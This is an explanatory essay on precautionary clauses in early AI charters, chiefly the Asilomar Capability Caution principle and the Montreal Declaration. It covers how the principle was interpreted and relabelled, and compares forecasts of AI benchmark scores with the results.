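# Precaution in early AI principles: capability caution and mitigation matched to risk, 2016 to 2021

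## What a precautionary clause is, and which early AI charters contain one

An AI principle document, often called a charter, is a published list of short statements about how people should build and use artificial intelligence (AI). Research institutes, universities, companies and governments issued many of them between 2016 and 2021. Each statement typically covers a subject such as privacy, fairness or safety in a sentence or two, and ignoring it usually carries no legal penalty. Some charters also contain a precautionary clause, a sentence on how to act when a harm is possible but unproven. Environmental lawyers, regulators and philosophers had already argued over such clauses for decades, mostly about pollution and chemicals, and their arguments can help interpret the AI versions.

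### The Asilomar and Montreal charters

The best-known precautionary clauses on AI are in the Future of Life Institute's *Asilomar AI Principles* (2017), a list of 23 principles. The institute's *Submission to the Global Digital Compact* (2023), written for a United Nations consultation, describes it as an independent non-profit that fosters the benefits of technology and mitigates its risks. In January 2017 the institute gathered AI researchers, economists, legal scholars, ethicists and philosophers at Asilomar in California, where scientists had met in 1975 to discuss recombinant DNA (genetic material joined from different organisms). The participants voted on the draft principles before the institute published the list. The principles are not all addressed to the same people. Some concern teams that develop AI systems, or the designers and builders of advanced AI; under one, researchers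 and policy-makers should have a healthy exchange; elsewhere the drafters wrote only "we".

Principles 19 to 22 appear under the heading "Longer-term Issues". Principle 19, Capability Caution, states that because there is no consensus, "we should avoid strong assumptions regarding upper limits on future AI capabilities". Principle 20, Importance, states that advanced AI might profoundly change "the history of life on Earth", so people should put "commensurate care and resources" into planning for it and managing it. Principle 21, Risks, states that the risks of AI systems, "especially catastrophic or existential risks", require "planning and mitigation efforts commensurate with their expected impact". Existential risks are those that threaten the survival or the whole future of humanity, and expected impact is usually read as the probability of a harm multiplied by its size. Principle 22,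 Self-Improvement, calls for "strict safety and control measures" for systems that could rapidly and repeatedly make better versions of themselves, or rapidly copy themselves.

Two terms help explain the phrase "advanced AI". Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches humans across most cognitive tasks, and superintelligence is AI that far exceeds them. A program that plays Go better than any human is neither, because it can only play Go. The Asilomar AI Principles use "superintelligence" in principle 23 without defining it, and they do not use "AGI".

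The other main charter is *The Montréal Declaration for a Responsible Development of Artificial Intelligence* (Dilhac, Abrassart and colleagues, 2018), which sets out ten principles, each with a numbered list of more specific demands. Université de Montréal launched the project on 3 November 2017, and the finished text appeared in December 2018 after a public consultation. Marc-Antoine Dilhac, a philosopher at the university, led a drafting team that included the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio and specialists in law, public health and bioethics. They addressed the declaration to "public and private stakeholders and policymakers at the local, national and international level" and invited members of the public to sign. Under the eighth principle, on prudence, everyone involved in AI development should anticipate and avoid harmful consequences of its use. The ten principles do not mention AGI or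 superintelligence. Other bodies also wrote precautionary clauses, but these two charters are the main examples.

The charter writers explained why they thought principles were needed. Dilhac and colleagues began their preamble by observing that machines could now perform tasks once thought to require natural intelligence, such as learning and recognising objects. They then listed risks ranging from disrupted labour markets to interference in politics. The California legislators who later endorsed the Asilomar list similarly wrote in their resolution, held in the policy archive AGORA as *California ACR 96 Asilomar AI Principles 2023* (2023), that AI had rapidly become more competent at image recognition, translation and games over the previous decade. Law had not kept up with the technology, and the second Asilomar principle includes the research question of how to update legal systems "to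 keep pace with AI". Charters could also be written quickly. The Montreal team took thirteen months from launch to publication, and by then it could already devote one part of its report to an overview of international recommendations on AI ethics.

### Weak and strong precaution

The precautionary principle, from which all such clauses derive, has no agreed wording. *Five charges against the precautionary principle* (Sandin, Peterson and colleagues, 2002) traces its origins back at least to German environmental legislation of the 1970s. The paper gives its basic message as the view that people should sometimes act against a possible hazard even when the evidence is too weak to treat the hazard as a scientific fact. It distinguishes this from prevention, which means acting against a harm when the evidence is conclusive and needs no special principle to justify it. Much of the demand for precaution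 came from experience. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Precautionary Principles* gives the example of asbestos. Regulators disregarded the chance that it caused lung disease while scientific proof was lacking, and by the time the proof arrived it was often too late to prevent severe damage.

The most quoted weak version of the precautionary principle is Principle 15 of the United Nations' *Rio Declaration on Environment and Development* (1992). It says that where there are "threats of serious or irreversible damage", a "lack of full scientific certainty" is not grounds for putting off cost-effective steps against environmental degradation.

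The Rio wording rules out only the use of scientific uncertainty as a reason for not taking precautions. A minister who refuses to limit emissions because the climate science is unfinished breaks the rule, but one who refuses because the limits would annoy voters does not. Turner and Hartzell (2004) made this point in *The Lack of Clarity in the Precautionary Principle*, noting that anyone who takes no precautions, but does not cite scientific uncertainty as the excuse, complies fully with the Rio wording. Sandin and colleagues called the Rio version "argumentative" because it limits the arguments people may use in a debate and prescribes no decision. They thought it had little philosophical interest, because arguing from ignorance is already a fallacy.

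According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the philosopher Daniel Steel draws a further implication from the Rio sentence. If uncertainty may never justify inaction, regulators need methods that produce an answer even when probabilities are unknown, which makes it harder to rely on conventional cost-benefit analysis. The Rio sentence may therefore change how officials decide, even though it does not tell them what to decide. But this depends on officials treating the sentence as a constraint on their methods, which its wording does not require.

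The standard strong version of the precautionary principle dates from January 1998, when 32 treaty negotiators, activists, scholars and scientists from the United States, Canada and Europe met at Wingspread, the headquarters of the Johnson Foundation. Their statement appears in the Science and Environmental Health Network's *Wingspread Conference on the Precautionary Principle* (1998). They called for precautionary measures when an activity raises "threats of harm to human health or the environment", even if "some cause and effect relationships are not fully established scientifically". They also placed the burden of proof on the proponent of the activity rather than the public.

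The burden of proof is the duty to supply evidence, and it falls either on those who say an activity is dangerous or on those who say it is safe. Suppose a company wants to sell a new pesticide and a few field studies hint that it kills bees. If the critics bear the burden, sales go ahead until someone shows the harm, and the company has a reason not to look too closely. If the company bears it, sales wait until the company shows that the product is safe, which gives it a motive to pay for studies. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that critics of precaution often misread it as requiring the proponent to prove safety with absolute certainty, which would stop all progress. Defenders ask for proof up to some threshold. The important question is then where to set that threshold, and the Wingspread participants did not answer it.

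Weak precaution forbids people to use uncertainty as an excuse for delay. Strong precaution calls for measures in response to an uncertain threat, and its Wingspread form also requires the proponent to show safety. Sandin and colleagues objected to the labels "weak" and "strong" because a rule about arguments differs in kind, not degree, from a rule about actions. They have a point, and the labels also hide the fact that the call for measures is separable from the shift in the burden of proof. As Turner and Hartzell observed, the main Wingspread sentence does not imply that the burden moves, and the participants had to add a separate sentence to say so. A drafter can therefore demand precautionary measures and still leave the whole burden of proof on critics.

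### The four parts of a clause

In his 1999 article "Dimensions of the Precautionary Principle", Per Sandin, a philosopher then at the Royal Institute of Technology in Stockholm, gave a more detailed way to compare versions of the principle than the two labels. He showed that most versions that prescribe action share four elements. Sandin and colleagues later combined them in a single conditional: if there is a threat, and the threat is uncertain, then some kind of action is mandatory. Drafters have to decide how to specify each element, so Rio and Wingspread can be compared on all four.

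| Part | Question | Rio, Principle 15 | Wingspread |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harm | Which harms count, and how bad must they be? | Serious or irreversible damage to the environment | Any harm to human health or the environment |
| Evidence | How much evidence, short of proof, is enough? | A "threat", with no stated minimum | A "threat", with no stated minimum; some causal links may remain open |
| Response | What should people do? | Not postpone cost-effective measures on grounds of uncertainty | Take "precautionary measures" of no stated kind, and examine all alternatives, including "no action" |
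| Force | Who is bound, and how? | States, "according to their capabilities"; the verb is "shall" | Nobody in particular in the main sentence; the verb is "should" |

Neil Manson, another philosopher, gave a similar analysis in "Formulating the Precautionary Principle" (2002). According to Turner and Hartzell's summary, he found three components in every version: a damage condition, a knowledge condition and a remedy, which match harm, evidence and response. He has no separate component for force, but it is worth keeping because two clauses with the same harm, evidence and response can still differ in whether anyone has to obey them. A clause's force depends only partly on its verb. The Rio text (United Nations, 1992) uses "shall", but it is a declaration and not a treaty, and a Cambridge collection that reprints it records its status as "In force: not applicable". The Wingspread participants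 declared that corporations, governments and scientists "must adopt a precautionary approach to all human endeavors", but they spoke for a private conference and could not bind anyone.

A clause's force also includes who must act. Turner and Hartzell complained that the main Wingspread sentence is in the passive voice, so a reader cannot tell who should take the measures or pay for them. They tried assigning the measures to whoever carries out or contributes to the risky activity, but this left doubtful cases. A shopper who buys food made from genetically modified crops contributes to the practice in some sense, and so perhaps does an official who fails to regulate it.

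The hardest part of a precautionary clause to write is how much evidence of a risk it requires. If the bare possibility of disaster is enough, the clause is useless, because almost anything might cause a disaster. Manson showed this with the catastrophe principle, which demands a remedy whenever a catastrophe is merely possible. The remedy might itself lead to catastrophe, so the principle also forbids the remedy. His argument parallels an old reply to Pascal's wager, the case for believing in God as insurance against hell. The reply is that, for all anyone knows, there is a god who punishes people for believing on those grounds. If the clause requires strong evidence, it no longer applies to the uncertain cases it was written for.

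Sandin and colleagues replied that the first horn does not apply, since they could find no authoritative version that demands action without any evidence of a hazard. They illustrated the worry with an invented food additive whose lifetime cancer risk is one in ten billion billion. A drafter can handle such cases by setting a cut-off below which regulators ignore a risk, or by describing the required evidence in words, as Swedish legislators did in 1985 when they asked for a "reasonable scientific foundation" before precautions against a chemical. The Swedish wording was a rare exception. Most versions that Sandin had reviewed did not specify a degree of evidence, and the same is true of both columns above.

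Response needs its own vocabulary, because "precautionary measures" can mean almost anything. Turner and Hartzell separated four kinds:

- abstinence, which means not doing the thing
- prevention, which lowers the probability of the harm
- mitigation, which reduces the amount of harm while the activity goes on
- amelioration, which repairs the damage afterwards

Banning a pesticide that kills bees is an example of abstinence, while setting up a fund to restock hives is an example of amelioration. A company could set up the fund, sell the pesticide everywhere, and claim to have taken precautions. People who do not understand how an activity causes harm will also struggle to say which measure would work against it.

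The four parts also depend on one another. In the economist Alan Randall's 2011 version of the principle, as the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes it, evidence stronger than E of a threat more serious than T calls for a remedy more potent than R. A drafter has to set these three thresholds together. For instance, if a remedy is likely to produce new knowledge about the threat, Randall would accept less evidence and a smaller threat before using it.

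Philosophers disagree about how precisely the precautionary principle can be stated. Turner and Hartzell revised the Wingspread sentence several times and concluded that every gain in precision made it less plausible. Sandin and colleagues were more hopeful. They conceded that the principle was poorly defined, but pointed out that other vague rules become workable over time as courts and agencies interpret them. That answer suits an AI charter much less well than environmental law, where regulators apply the principle to actual substances and judges review their decisions. No court hears cases under a charter, so whatever its drafters left vague is likely to stay vague.

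## The rule against assuming a limit on what AI can do

The Capability Caution principle advises against "strong assumptions regarding upper limits on future AI capabilities" because there is "no consensus". The rule concerns claims that AI will never pass a certain level of ability, or will not pass it within a stated time. Examples are "No computer will ever run a hospital" and "No computer will run a hospital before 2040".

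### What the wording covers

The drafters did not say what there is no consensus about, but the rest of the sentence implies that they meant how capable AI can become. Because the rule rests on disagreement, the reason for it would lapse if experts came to agree on a limit. That could take a long time. Fisher and Severini (2025) argue in *Making AI Inevitable* that disagreements about AI's future, particularly about whether AGI would transform society, are mostly about the history and future of technological change rather than the technologies themselves. If they are right, better tests of AI systems alone will not produce a consensus.

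"Strong" could describe a claim that covers a lot ("no machine will ever match a human at anything important") or one the speaker is very sure of ("there is a 95% chance that no AI will run a hospital by 2030"). The drafters set no threshold, so a forecaster who says 95% cannot tell whether she has broken the rule. The word "assumptions" narrows the rule further, since an assumption is something people take for granted. The rule does not forbid a physicist from arguing that the energy needed for computing limits what AI can do, because that is a conclusion.

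The rule concerns limits on AI in general, so a limit on one method of building it does not count. According to Brookings' *Are AI existential risks real and what should we do about them*, the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), a professional body, reported in March 2025 that 76% of 475 surveyed researchers thought "scaling up current AI approaches" unlikely or very unlikely to produce general intelligence. A researcher could give that answer and still believe that another approach has no ceiling. Claims about timing, such as "not within twenty years", are harder to classify, because they limit what AI will do in a given period and the drafters mentioned no period. The word "regarding" covers assumptions in both directions, so someone who takes it for granted that AI has no upper limit is also making a strong assumption.

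Capability Caution restricts what people may assume and requires no action. It names no harm, which is one of the four parts of a precautionary clause. Its evidence condition is that people disagree, its response is to avoid a belief, and its force is a "should" addressed to an unspecified "we". A company could train the largest system it can afford, test nothing and still comply, as long as its staff did not assume a limit on how capable the system might become. Principle 15 of the Rio Declaration also limits arguments, but it names a harm and the kind of measure that governments may not postpone. The Asilomar drafters left action to the three principles that follow Capability Caution, which supports them by ruling out an assumption. For example, the Risks principle requires mitigation to match a risk's expected impact, and Capability Caution prevents people from setting that impact at zero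 by assuming that dangerous AI is impossible.

### The ceilings that experts had assumed

Future of Life Institute staff prepared the Asilomar draft by reviewing existing reports on the opportunities and threats of AI, according to the institute's *A Principled AI Discussion in Asilomar* (2017). Three reports from the preceding eight years show how scientists and officials discussed the limits of AI.

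In 2008 Eric Horvitz, then president of the AAAI, convened a panel of leading AI researchers. They met in February 2009 at Asilomar, which Horvitz and his co-chair Bart Selman chose partly because the 1975 meeting on recombinant DNA was held there. *AAAI Presidential Panel on Long-Term AI Futures* (Horvitz and Selman, 2009) reported "overall skepticism about the prospect of an intelligence explosion", a process in which computers design computers more intelligent than themselves. The panellists also doubted that people would lose control of intelligent systems on a large scale. The chairs wrote that AI scientists themselves found the field's progress somewhat disappointing. One subgroup wanted to tell the public about "the low likelihood of the radical outcomes", but it also saw value in more research on verifying how complex systems behave, and some members wanted technical work on how likely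 an intelligence explosion was. The panel therefore judged radical outcomes unlikely but did not claim a limit on what AI could do. In a later slide deck, *Intelligence Explosion*, Selman summed up the panel's mood as favouring careful study without urgency. He added that about five years later a good fraction of AI researchers had changed their minds, mainly because machines were starting to see and hear.

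The 2009 meeting inspired Stanford University's One Hundred Year Study on Artificial Intelligence, which published its first findings as *Artificial Intelligence and Life in 2030* (2016). Its 17-member panel wrote that there was "no race of superhuman robots on the horizon or probably even possible". The words "probably even possible" come closer than anything else in the three reports to assuming a limit on AI with no time frame. The panel's evidence was that AI systems are specialised and that each application takes years of focused research. That is a good reason to expect no general system soon, but it does not show that one is impossible. Max Tegmark, the president of the Future of Life Institute, called the claim controversial at the time, in a news article that gotcha! reposted, and said that some AI researchers viewed it as too pessimistic.

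At least two members of the Stanford panel expressed milder views under their own names. Oren Etzioni (2016), head of the Allen Institute for Artificial Intelligence, counted superintelligence among the valid concerns about AI, but wrote that the data did not support predictions of it "on the foreseeable horizon". The roboticist Rodney Brooks wrote in an essay that human-level AI is possible in principle, but that people may not be smart enough to build it.

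The third report, the National Science and Technology Council's *Preparing for the Future of Artificial Intelligence* (2016), came from the White House in October, three months before the Asilomar conference. Its cover letter called it "very unlikely" that machines would show broadly applicable intelligence at a human level within 20 years. The council wrote that it shared the consensus of private-sector experts that "General AI will not be achieved for at least decades". A footnote weakens this claim by giving the range of expert opinion as 2030, then only 14 years away, to centuries away. Elsewhere the council cited a survey in which half of the AI researchers thought human-level AI at least 50% likely by 2040. If the Asilomar drafters had dates in mind as well as limits, their opening phrase directly contradicts the council.

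The council concluded that concerns about superintelligence "should have little impact on current policy". It reasoned that the government should adopt almost exactly the same policies whether or not the fears were justified. It should deal with today's security, privacy and safety risks, and fund some research on longer-term capabilities. This argument assumes that AGI is not close, though it does not assume a limit on what AI can do. If the fears were justified and AGI were five years away, a government would hardly want the same policies. President Obama also assumed there would be time. *White House submissions and report on AI safety* (2016), a digest by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that studies how to make advanced AI safe, includes an interview in which he saw "some prudence" in looking for benchmarks that would show general intelligence approaching. He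 expected that a later generation, perhaps "our grandkids", would be able to see it coming and work out what to do.

Sceptics had sent the White House firmer statements, which MIRI also excerpted. The AAAI said that most AI researchers were sceptical about the prospects of superintelligent AI and that "false perceptions of threat" should not curtail research. An AI group within the Association for Computing Machinery, a society of computer scientists, wrote that superhuman, broadly intelligent AI was decades away "and might never be realized". These are still claims about likelihood and dates, so a principle that only stops people from ruling out high capability would hardly affect them. Anyone who hoped to change government policy with the Asilomar sentence had to draw a stronger conclusion from it.

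### Three readings

The narrowest interpretation, the open-mind reading, is that people should not rule out highly capable AI. The wording most plainly supports this reading. An official could accept it, still believe that AGI is very unlikely before 2036, and change no policies.

The Future of Life Institute itself promoted a more demanding interpretation on its website. In *How Smart Can AI Get?*, Ariel Conn (2017) wrote that until there is concrete evidence of what AI can achieve, "it's safer to assume that there are no upper limits" and to plan accordingly. Conn extends the rule from beliefs to plans. She also changes what would end the rule, from consensus to evidence, which puts the burden of proof on people who claim that there is a ceiling. Taken literally, her advice breaks the principle, because assuming no upper limit is a strong assumption. The conflict goes away if she meant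 a planning assumption, as when an engineer designs a lift for a full load without believing that every trip will be full.

In *The capability caution principle and the principle of maximal awkwardness*, the researcher Anders Sandberg pointed out that the principle, as the institute had worded it, "goes both ways", so people should not assume that the limits are extremely high either. Problems might grow in complexity so quickly that no system can hold more than about seven things in working memory, which would limit the depth of its insights. Perhaps nobody, however intelligent, can manipulate people reliably. Sandberg did not think these possibilities justified complacency. He concluded mainly that people should not count on very intelligent AI to solve their problems, for example by having one smart system monitor another.

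This rests on his principle of maximal awkwardness, which is to design for whichever possibility would be hardest to deal with. Someone building a product usually has the most trouble if nothing works, while someone worried about safety has the most trouble if something works spectacularly well in the near future. A planner should therefore assume that AI will be very capable when asking what damage it could do, and much less capable when relying on it for protection. A planner who follows Conn's wording everywhere gets the first assumption right but may get the second badly wrong.

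### From an open mind to a plan

Getting from not ruling out highly capable AI to planning for it requires an extra premise, that being unprepared would cost so much more than preparing that even a small probability is enough. Suppose highly capable AI arrives with probability p, and preparing for it costs C and would prevent a loss of L if it arrives. Preparing is then worthwhile on average when p × L is greater than C. The open-mind reading establishes only that p is above zero. If preparation costs $1 billion and would prevent a loss of $10 trillion, p has to be more than 1 in 10,000 for preparing to be worthwhile, and a person with an open mind might put it at 1 in a million.

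Sandberg described his approach as one "based on potential loss rather than probability", and conceded that in the history of AI wild dreams have rarely come true. Not all the losses he had in mind involved extinction. Hedge funds smarter than human traders, automated engineering available to anyone, or large-scale identity theft could each do serious damage. He accepted that rational people ignore some risks because they are unlikely enough, but he held that they need good reasons to think so, and that uncertainty is not one. His argument therefore differs from the catastrophe principle that Manson criticised, which requires a remedy whenever disaster is merely possible. It also depends on probability more than his description suggests.

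Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist at the University of Louisville, gave the boldest defence of the no-limit reading when Conn interviewed him. He said that researchers in cryptography and complexity theory (the study of how hard problems are to compute) assume the worst case, and that AI safety researchers should likewise assume that AI "will become maximally capable" and prepare for it. "If we are wrong," he added, "we will still be in great shape." Andrew Critch of MIRI had made a related point to the White House. He wrote that machine learning researchers tended to build something and see what happened, and that the scientists who will one day develop AGI need more of a "security mindset", the habit of searching creatively for ways a system might fail.

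The comparison with cryptography supports a weaker rule than the one Yampolskiy drew from it, because cryptographers do limit the opponents they plan for. Almost every cipher in everyday use is secure only against an attacker with limited computing power. The one-time pad is secure even against an attacker with unlimited computing power, but it needs a secret key as long as the message, which makes it impractical for most users. Designers choose a generous safety margin and stop where more security would be impractical. By analogy, AI developers should plan for systems far more capable than the ones they expect, but not for systems with unlimited capabilities.

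Some precautions would be worthwhile even if powerful AI never arrived, but others could do harm. Research on verifying how complex systems behave is useful for the systems people already have, and the AAAI panel recommended it in 2009 despite doubting that an intelligence explosion would happen. But if a regulator delays or forbids a life-saving system because of a capability that never appears, people die who could have been saved. Etzioni complained that gloomy predictions often leave out AI's potential to prevent medical errors and car accidents. Some precautions might even increase the danger, since the Stanford panel warned that fear and suspicion could slow AI or "drive it underground", which would get in the way of safety research. *AI4People* (Floridi, Cowls et al., 2018), a European set of recommendations for AI policy, counted underuse of AI as a harm and compared it to the public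 backlash against genetically modified crops.

A defender of Yampolskiy can answer that delay postpones most benefits without destroying them, while a catastrophe may be permanent. That is a good argument for accepting some delay, but it requires estimates of how likely the catastrophe is and how many people would suffer in the meantime, which a worst-case assumption was supposed to make unnecessary. Yampolskiy's claim holds for precautions that are worth taking anyway, but whether it holds for those with serious drawbacks is an open question.

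### Why people who disagreed could all sign

Each Asilomar principle had the support of at least 90% of the conference participants, but supporters of the same principle may have interpreted it differently. Yampolskiy and the four other signatories whom Conn quoted all thought that people should not assume upper limits on what AI can do, but their reasons support different interpretations of the rule.

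Stefano Ermon, a computer scientist at Stanford, argued that people a hundred years ago could hardly have imagined today's world, so prediction is very hard and "it's better to play it safe". The difficulty of prediction is a good reason to keep an open mind, but it does not show which course is safe. Someone like Etzioni could appeal to it just as easily when listing the benefits of AI.

Guruduth Banavar, a vice president of IBM Research, did not want "artificial limits on how advanced AI can be". He meant limits that people impose on AI, whereas the drafters wrote about limits that people assume AI has. Banavar and Yampolskiy might cite the principle on opposite sides of the same restriction, with Banavar opposing it.

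Francesca Rossi, another IBM researcher, favoured systems that augment human intelligence over systems that replace it, and saw no upper limit to how far such systems could improve people's decisions and lives. This optimistic view is also a strong assumption, and one to avoid under Sandberg's two-sided reading. Her optimism did not commit her to any particular method. AIhub's *AAAI 2025 presidential panel on the future of AI research* (2025) names her as leader of the March 2025 AAAI report, whose survey found that most respondents doubted that scaling up current approaches would be enough.

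Dan Weld of the University of Washington agreed with the rule because, as a scientist, he was against "strong or unjustified assumptions about anything". But it bothered him because it seemed to suggest a danger that AI would become generally superhuman very soon. He thought this would distract people from nearer and more important problems. He worried much more about job losses, and about a terrorist programming an AI system to kill all Americans, than about a system deciding to do so by itself.

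The wording gives little support to Weld's view on timing. The drafters put the principle under "Longer-term Issues" without a date, and a person can refuse to assume a limit on AI while thinking that dangerous AI is far away. The Berkeley computer scientist Stuart Russell took a similar position when the Stanford report appeared, agreeing that AI was not an imminent threat to humankind but questioning whether the panel's outlook was too rosy. Weld's examples also depend on capability. The number of jobs lost depends on how much AI systems can do, and a terrorist with a weak system cannot kill all Americans. Someone who assumes a low limit will underestimate these harms too.

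Weld's complaint about distraction is harder to answer. People do not usually warn against an assumption unless they think it is causing trouble now, so he had some reason to think the principle implied urgency. Conn's gloss strengthened his complaint, because planning for AI without limits takes researchers and money away from other work. The principle does not address how much attention the distant problem deserves.

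### "Capability caution" as a label

A year later, the AI4People project, chaired by the Oxford philosopher Luciano Floridi, compared six sets of AI principles, including the Asilomar and Montreal charters. Its paper, which Rossi co-wrote, sorted their 47 principles under the four traditional headings of bioethics (beneficence, non-maleficence, autonomy and justice) and a new one, explicability. The section on non-maleficence, the duty to do no harm, has the principle's name in its title, "Privacy, Security and 'Capability Caution'". Its summary of the Asilomar list includes an AI arms race, recursive self-improvement, and the need for "caution" around "upper limits on future AI capabilities".

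The quoted words are all in the original, but Floridi and colleagues changed the meaning by leaving out that the Asilomar drafters asked for caution about assumptions. A reader who has not seen the original would probably take "caution around upper limits" to mean that developers should be careful as AI nears a maximum level of ability, or that somebody should set a maximum. Either would be a rule about building AI, whereas the Asilomar sentence is about what people may assume.

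*A Unified Framework of Five Principles for AI in Society* (Floridi and Cowls, 2019) took the change further. It kept "Capability Caution" in the section heading but dropped the phrase about upper limits from the text. The section covers privacy, misuse, the arms race, "secure constraints" and recursive self-improvement, which belongs to a different Asilomar principle, number 22. By this point "capability caution" meant roughly "be careful with powerful AI". That is a sensible request to developers and closer to a precautionary measure than the original, but it doesn't rule out confidently assuming a limit on what AI can do.

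Floridi and Cowls also wrote that their five principles "capture every one of the 47 principles" in the six documents. From the Asilomar list they had left out only the five principles on research issues, so Capability Caution was one of the 47, but it does not fit any of their five. Avoiding harm is a separate matter, since a person can assume a low limit on AI without harming anyone, and a developer can do great harm without any view about limits. The mismatch matters because the five-part framework spread much further than the Asilomar sentence. According to Floridi and Cowls, the European Commission's expert group largely adopted the framework for its 2019 ethics guidelines. They wrote that these guidelines in turn influenced the recommendation on AI that the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development issued the same year, which reached 42 countries. Officials who met the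 Asilomar list through this framework would have found a duty to avoid harm but no advice about what to assume about AI's limits.

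## How predictions of AI's limits have fared

The Capability Caution principle is based on a lack of consensus, but a poor forecasting record would also support it. If people who predict AI's limits usually set them too low, the principle is good advice even where experts agree. The broad claims of 2016 can't be checked yet, because the White House council's 20-year forecast runs until 2036 and the Stanford panel gave no date. Forecasts of benchmark scores are easier to check. A benchmark is a fixed set of test problems, and a forecaster predicts the best score that any AI system will reach on it by a given date.

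Jacob Steinhardt, a computer scientist at Berkeley, ran an early AI forecasting contest in August 2021 on Hypermind, a platform that pays professional forecasters for accuracy. In *AI forecasting one year in* (2022), he compared the first forecasts with the results. Metaculus, which pools its users' predictions, later carried similar questions, including *What will be state-of-the-art performance on the MATH dataset*. The Forecasting Research Institute questioned both AI specialists and superforecasters (generalists with a strong record of predictions). It scored part of its 2022 tournament in *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, and reported on a newer panel of experts in *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* and *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026).

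| Forecasters and date | Question | Forecast | Outcome | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hypermind, Aug–Sept 2021 | Best score on MATH (competition maths), June 2022 | 12.7% | 50.3% | 37.6 points too low |
| Hypermind, Aug–Sept 2021 | Best score on MMLU (multiple-choice exams), June 2022 | 57.1% | About 68% | About 11 points too low |
| Metaculus users, before June 2023 | Best score on MATH, June 2023 | 76.3% | 69.6% | 6.7 points too high |
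| AI experts, 2022 | Gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 | 8.6% chance | Gold in July 2025 | They gave it about 1 chance in 12 |
| Superforecasters, 2022 | The same | 2.3% chance | Gold in July 2025 | They gave it about 1 chance in 43 |
| Expert panel, Nov–Dec 2025 | Best score on LiveCodeBench Pro Hard (programming), 2026 | 14% | At least 33% | At least 19 points too low |
| Expert panel, Apr–May 2026 | Longest software task that AI completes 80% of the time, end of 2026 | 3.4 hours | 3.1 hours by 8 May | Open until the end of 2026 |

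### Scores that arrived early

When Steinhardt's group released the MATH benchmark, at least one person told them it was pointless because the problems were too far beyond what machine learning models could do. The Hypermind forecasters were less dismissive, but they expected the best score, which was 6.9% when the contest opened, to take until 2025 to pass 50%. Steinhardt found even that surprisingly fast. Researchers published a score of 50.3% on 30 June 2022, the day the first forecasts came due. If the score had been published a day later, the forecasters would have looked much more accurate for another year.

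Steinhardt considered whether his forecasters were bad at the job. Hypermind's software limited how much uncertainty they could express, which may have made some predictions too narrow. But Eli Lifland, one of the forecasters, thought there was about a 90% chance that the MATH result would have been above his 95th percentile even with better software. Steinhardt had also paid Samotsvety, a forecasting group with a good record, about $2,500 to predict the MATH score for 2026. Without the software limit, they still gave only about a one in four chance that the 2026 score would be higher than the 2022 result.

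A reader who commented on Steinhardt's post argued that the low scores on MATH were weak evidence of how hard the problems were, because only a couple of models had been tested on it when the forecasters made their predictions. On LAMBADA, an earlier language benchmark, the best score had risen from 7.3% to 49% within a year of the test's release. The reader thought the forecasters should have given even a score of 80% on MATH more than a 5% chance, but conceded that this was hindsight.

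The 2022 tournament brought together 169 experts and superforecasters. Across the Olympiad and three benchmarks, superforecasters gave the results that AI systems achieved an average probability of 9.7%, and experts gave them 24.6%, according to the Forecasting Research Institute. The same participants were too optimistic about green technology, so their low forecasts for AI do not reflect general pessimism about new technology. Superforecasters expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $4.50 a kilogram in 2024 and experts expected $3.50, but it cost $7.50. Superforecasters also overestimated how much carbon dioxide machines would capture from the air by a factor of 32, and experts by a factor of 60. Over the whole set of questions, individual forecasters did worse than a simple rule that extended the current trend.

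The error on LiveCodeBench Pro Hard looks just as large. The median expert expected 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached 33% soon after the survey closed, about five years ahead of the forecast. A reader's comment on the Forecasting Research Institute's post makes the jump look smaller. The set had only 15 problems, so each was worth almost seven points. The four leading models before GPT-5.2 had solved one problem each, and three different problems between them. GPT-5.2 solved five, which was five times as many as any earlier model but two more than those four combined.

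The panel's forecasts of task length may also prove too low. METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, measures the longest software task a model can complete, in terms of the time a human expert would need. When the survey opened on 20 April 2026, the best model could complete 1.5-hour tasks with 80% success. On 8 May, before the survey closed, METR added an early version of Anthropic's Mythos, which reached 3 hours and 6 minutes. The Forecasting Research Institute noted that this was already within the range of the median predictions for the end of the year. By early March, a forecaster writing in Planned Obsolescence's *Hurtling through 2026* (2026) had also found a mid-January prediction about task length clearly too conservative. The forecaster thought for a while that AI had got a paper into a top mathematics journal, contrary to another January prediction, but found the case ambiguous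 on a closer look.

### How long a benchmark holds

MATH marked a limit of AI ability for less than a year. The best score rose from 6.9% in August 2021 to 50.3% in June 2022 and 69.6% in June 2023. Another paper reported 84.3% two months later, but in that test GPT-4 could write and run code, and MATH's problems come from contests that did not allow calculators. The rule existed because a program can try a thousand possible answers and pick the one that works, which tests a different skill. The 84.3% is therefore not comparable with the other three scores.

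Google and OpenAI both announced experimental models that had solved five of the six Olympiad problems, just enough for a gold medal. Epoch AI's *We didn't learn much from the IMO* (2025) explains why researchers learned little about AI progress from this. By bad luck, the five problems were no harder than ones AI systems could already solve, and the sixth was much harder than anything they had solved. If the fifth problem had been slightly harder, there might have been no gold that year. The forecasters who gave gold a 2.3% chance were still badly wrong, but mostly about how fast AI would improve between 2022 and mid-2025.

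Test designers now find it hard to write problems that AI won't soon solve. In May 2026 Greg Burnham of Epoch AI argued in a newsletter titled "RIP classic reasoning benchmarks" that a new benchmark must give up at least one of four features: a text-only format, short tasks, easy grading, or human experts who still outperform AI. Each of the first three makes a test cheaper to run or mark. If Burnham is right, tests on which experts still outperform AI will be slower and more expensive, and they'll produce fewer clear results for checking forecasts.

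### Forecasts that ran ahead of events

Forecasters have also overestimated progress. One of the four benchmarks in Steinhardt's 2021 contest measured how accurately systems classify images altered to fool them. The forecasters expected 70.4% accuracy by June 2022, and the best system fell somewhat short. This benchmark tests robustness, which means reliability under hostile or unusual conditions, and it was the only one of the four on which progress was slower than expected.

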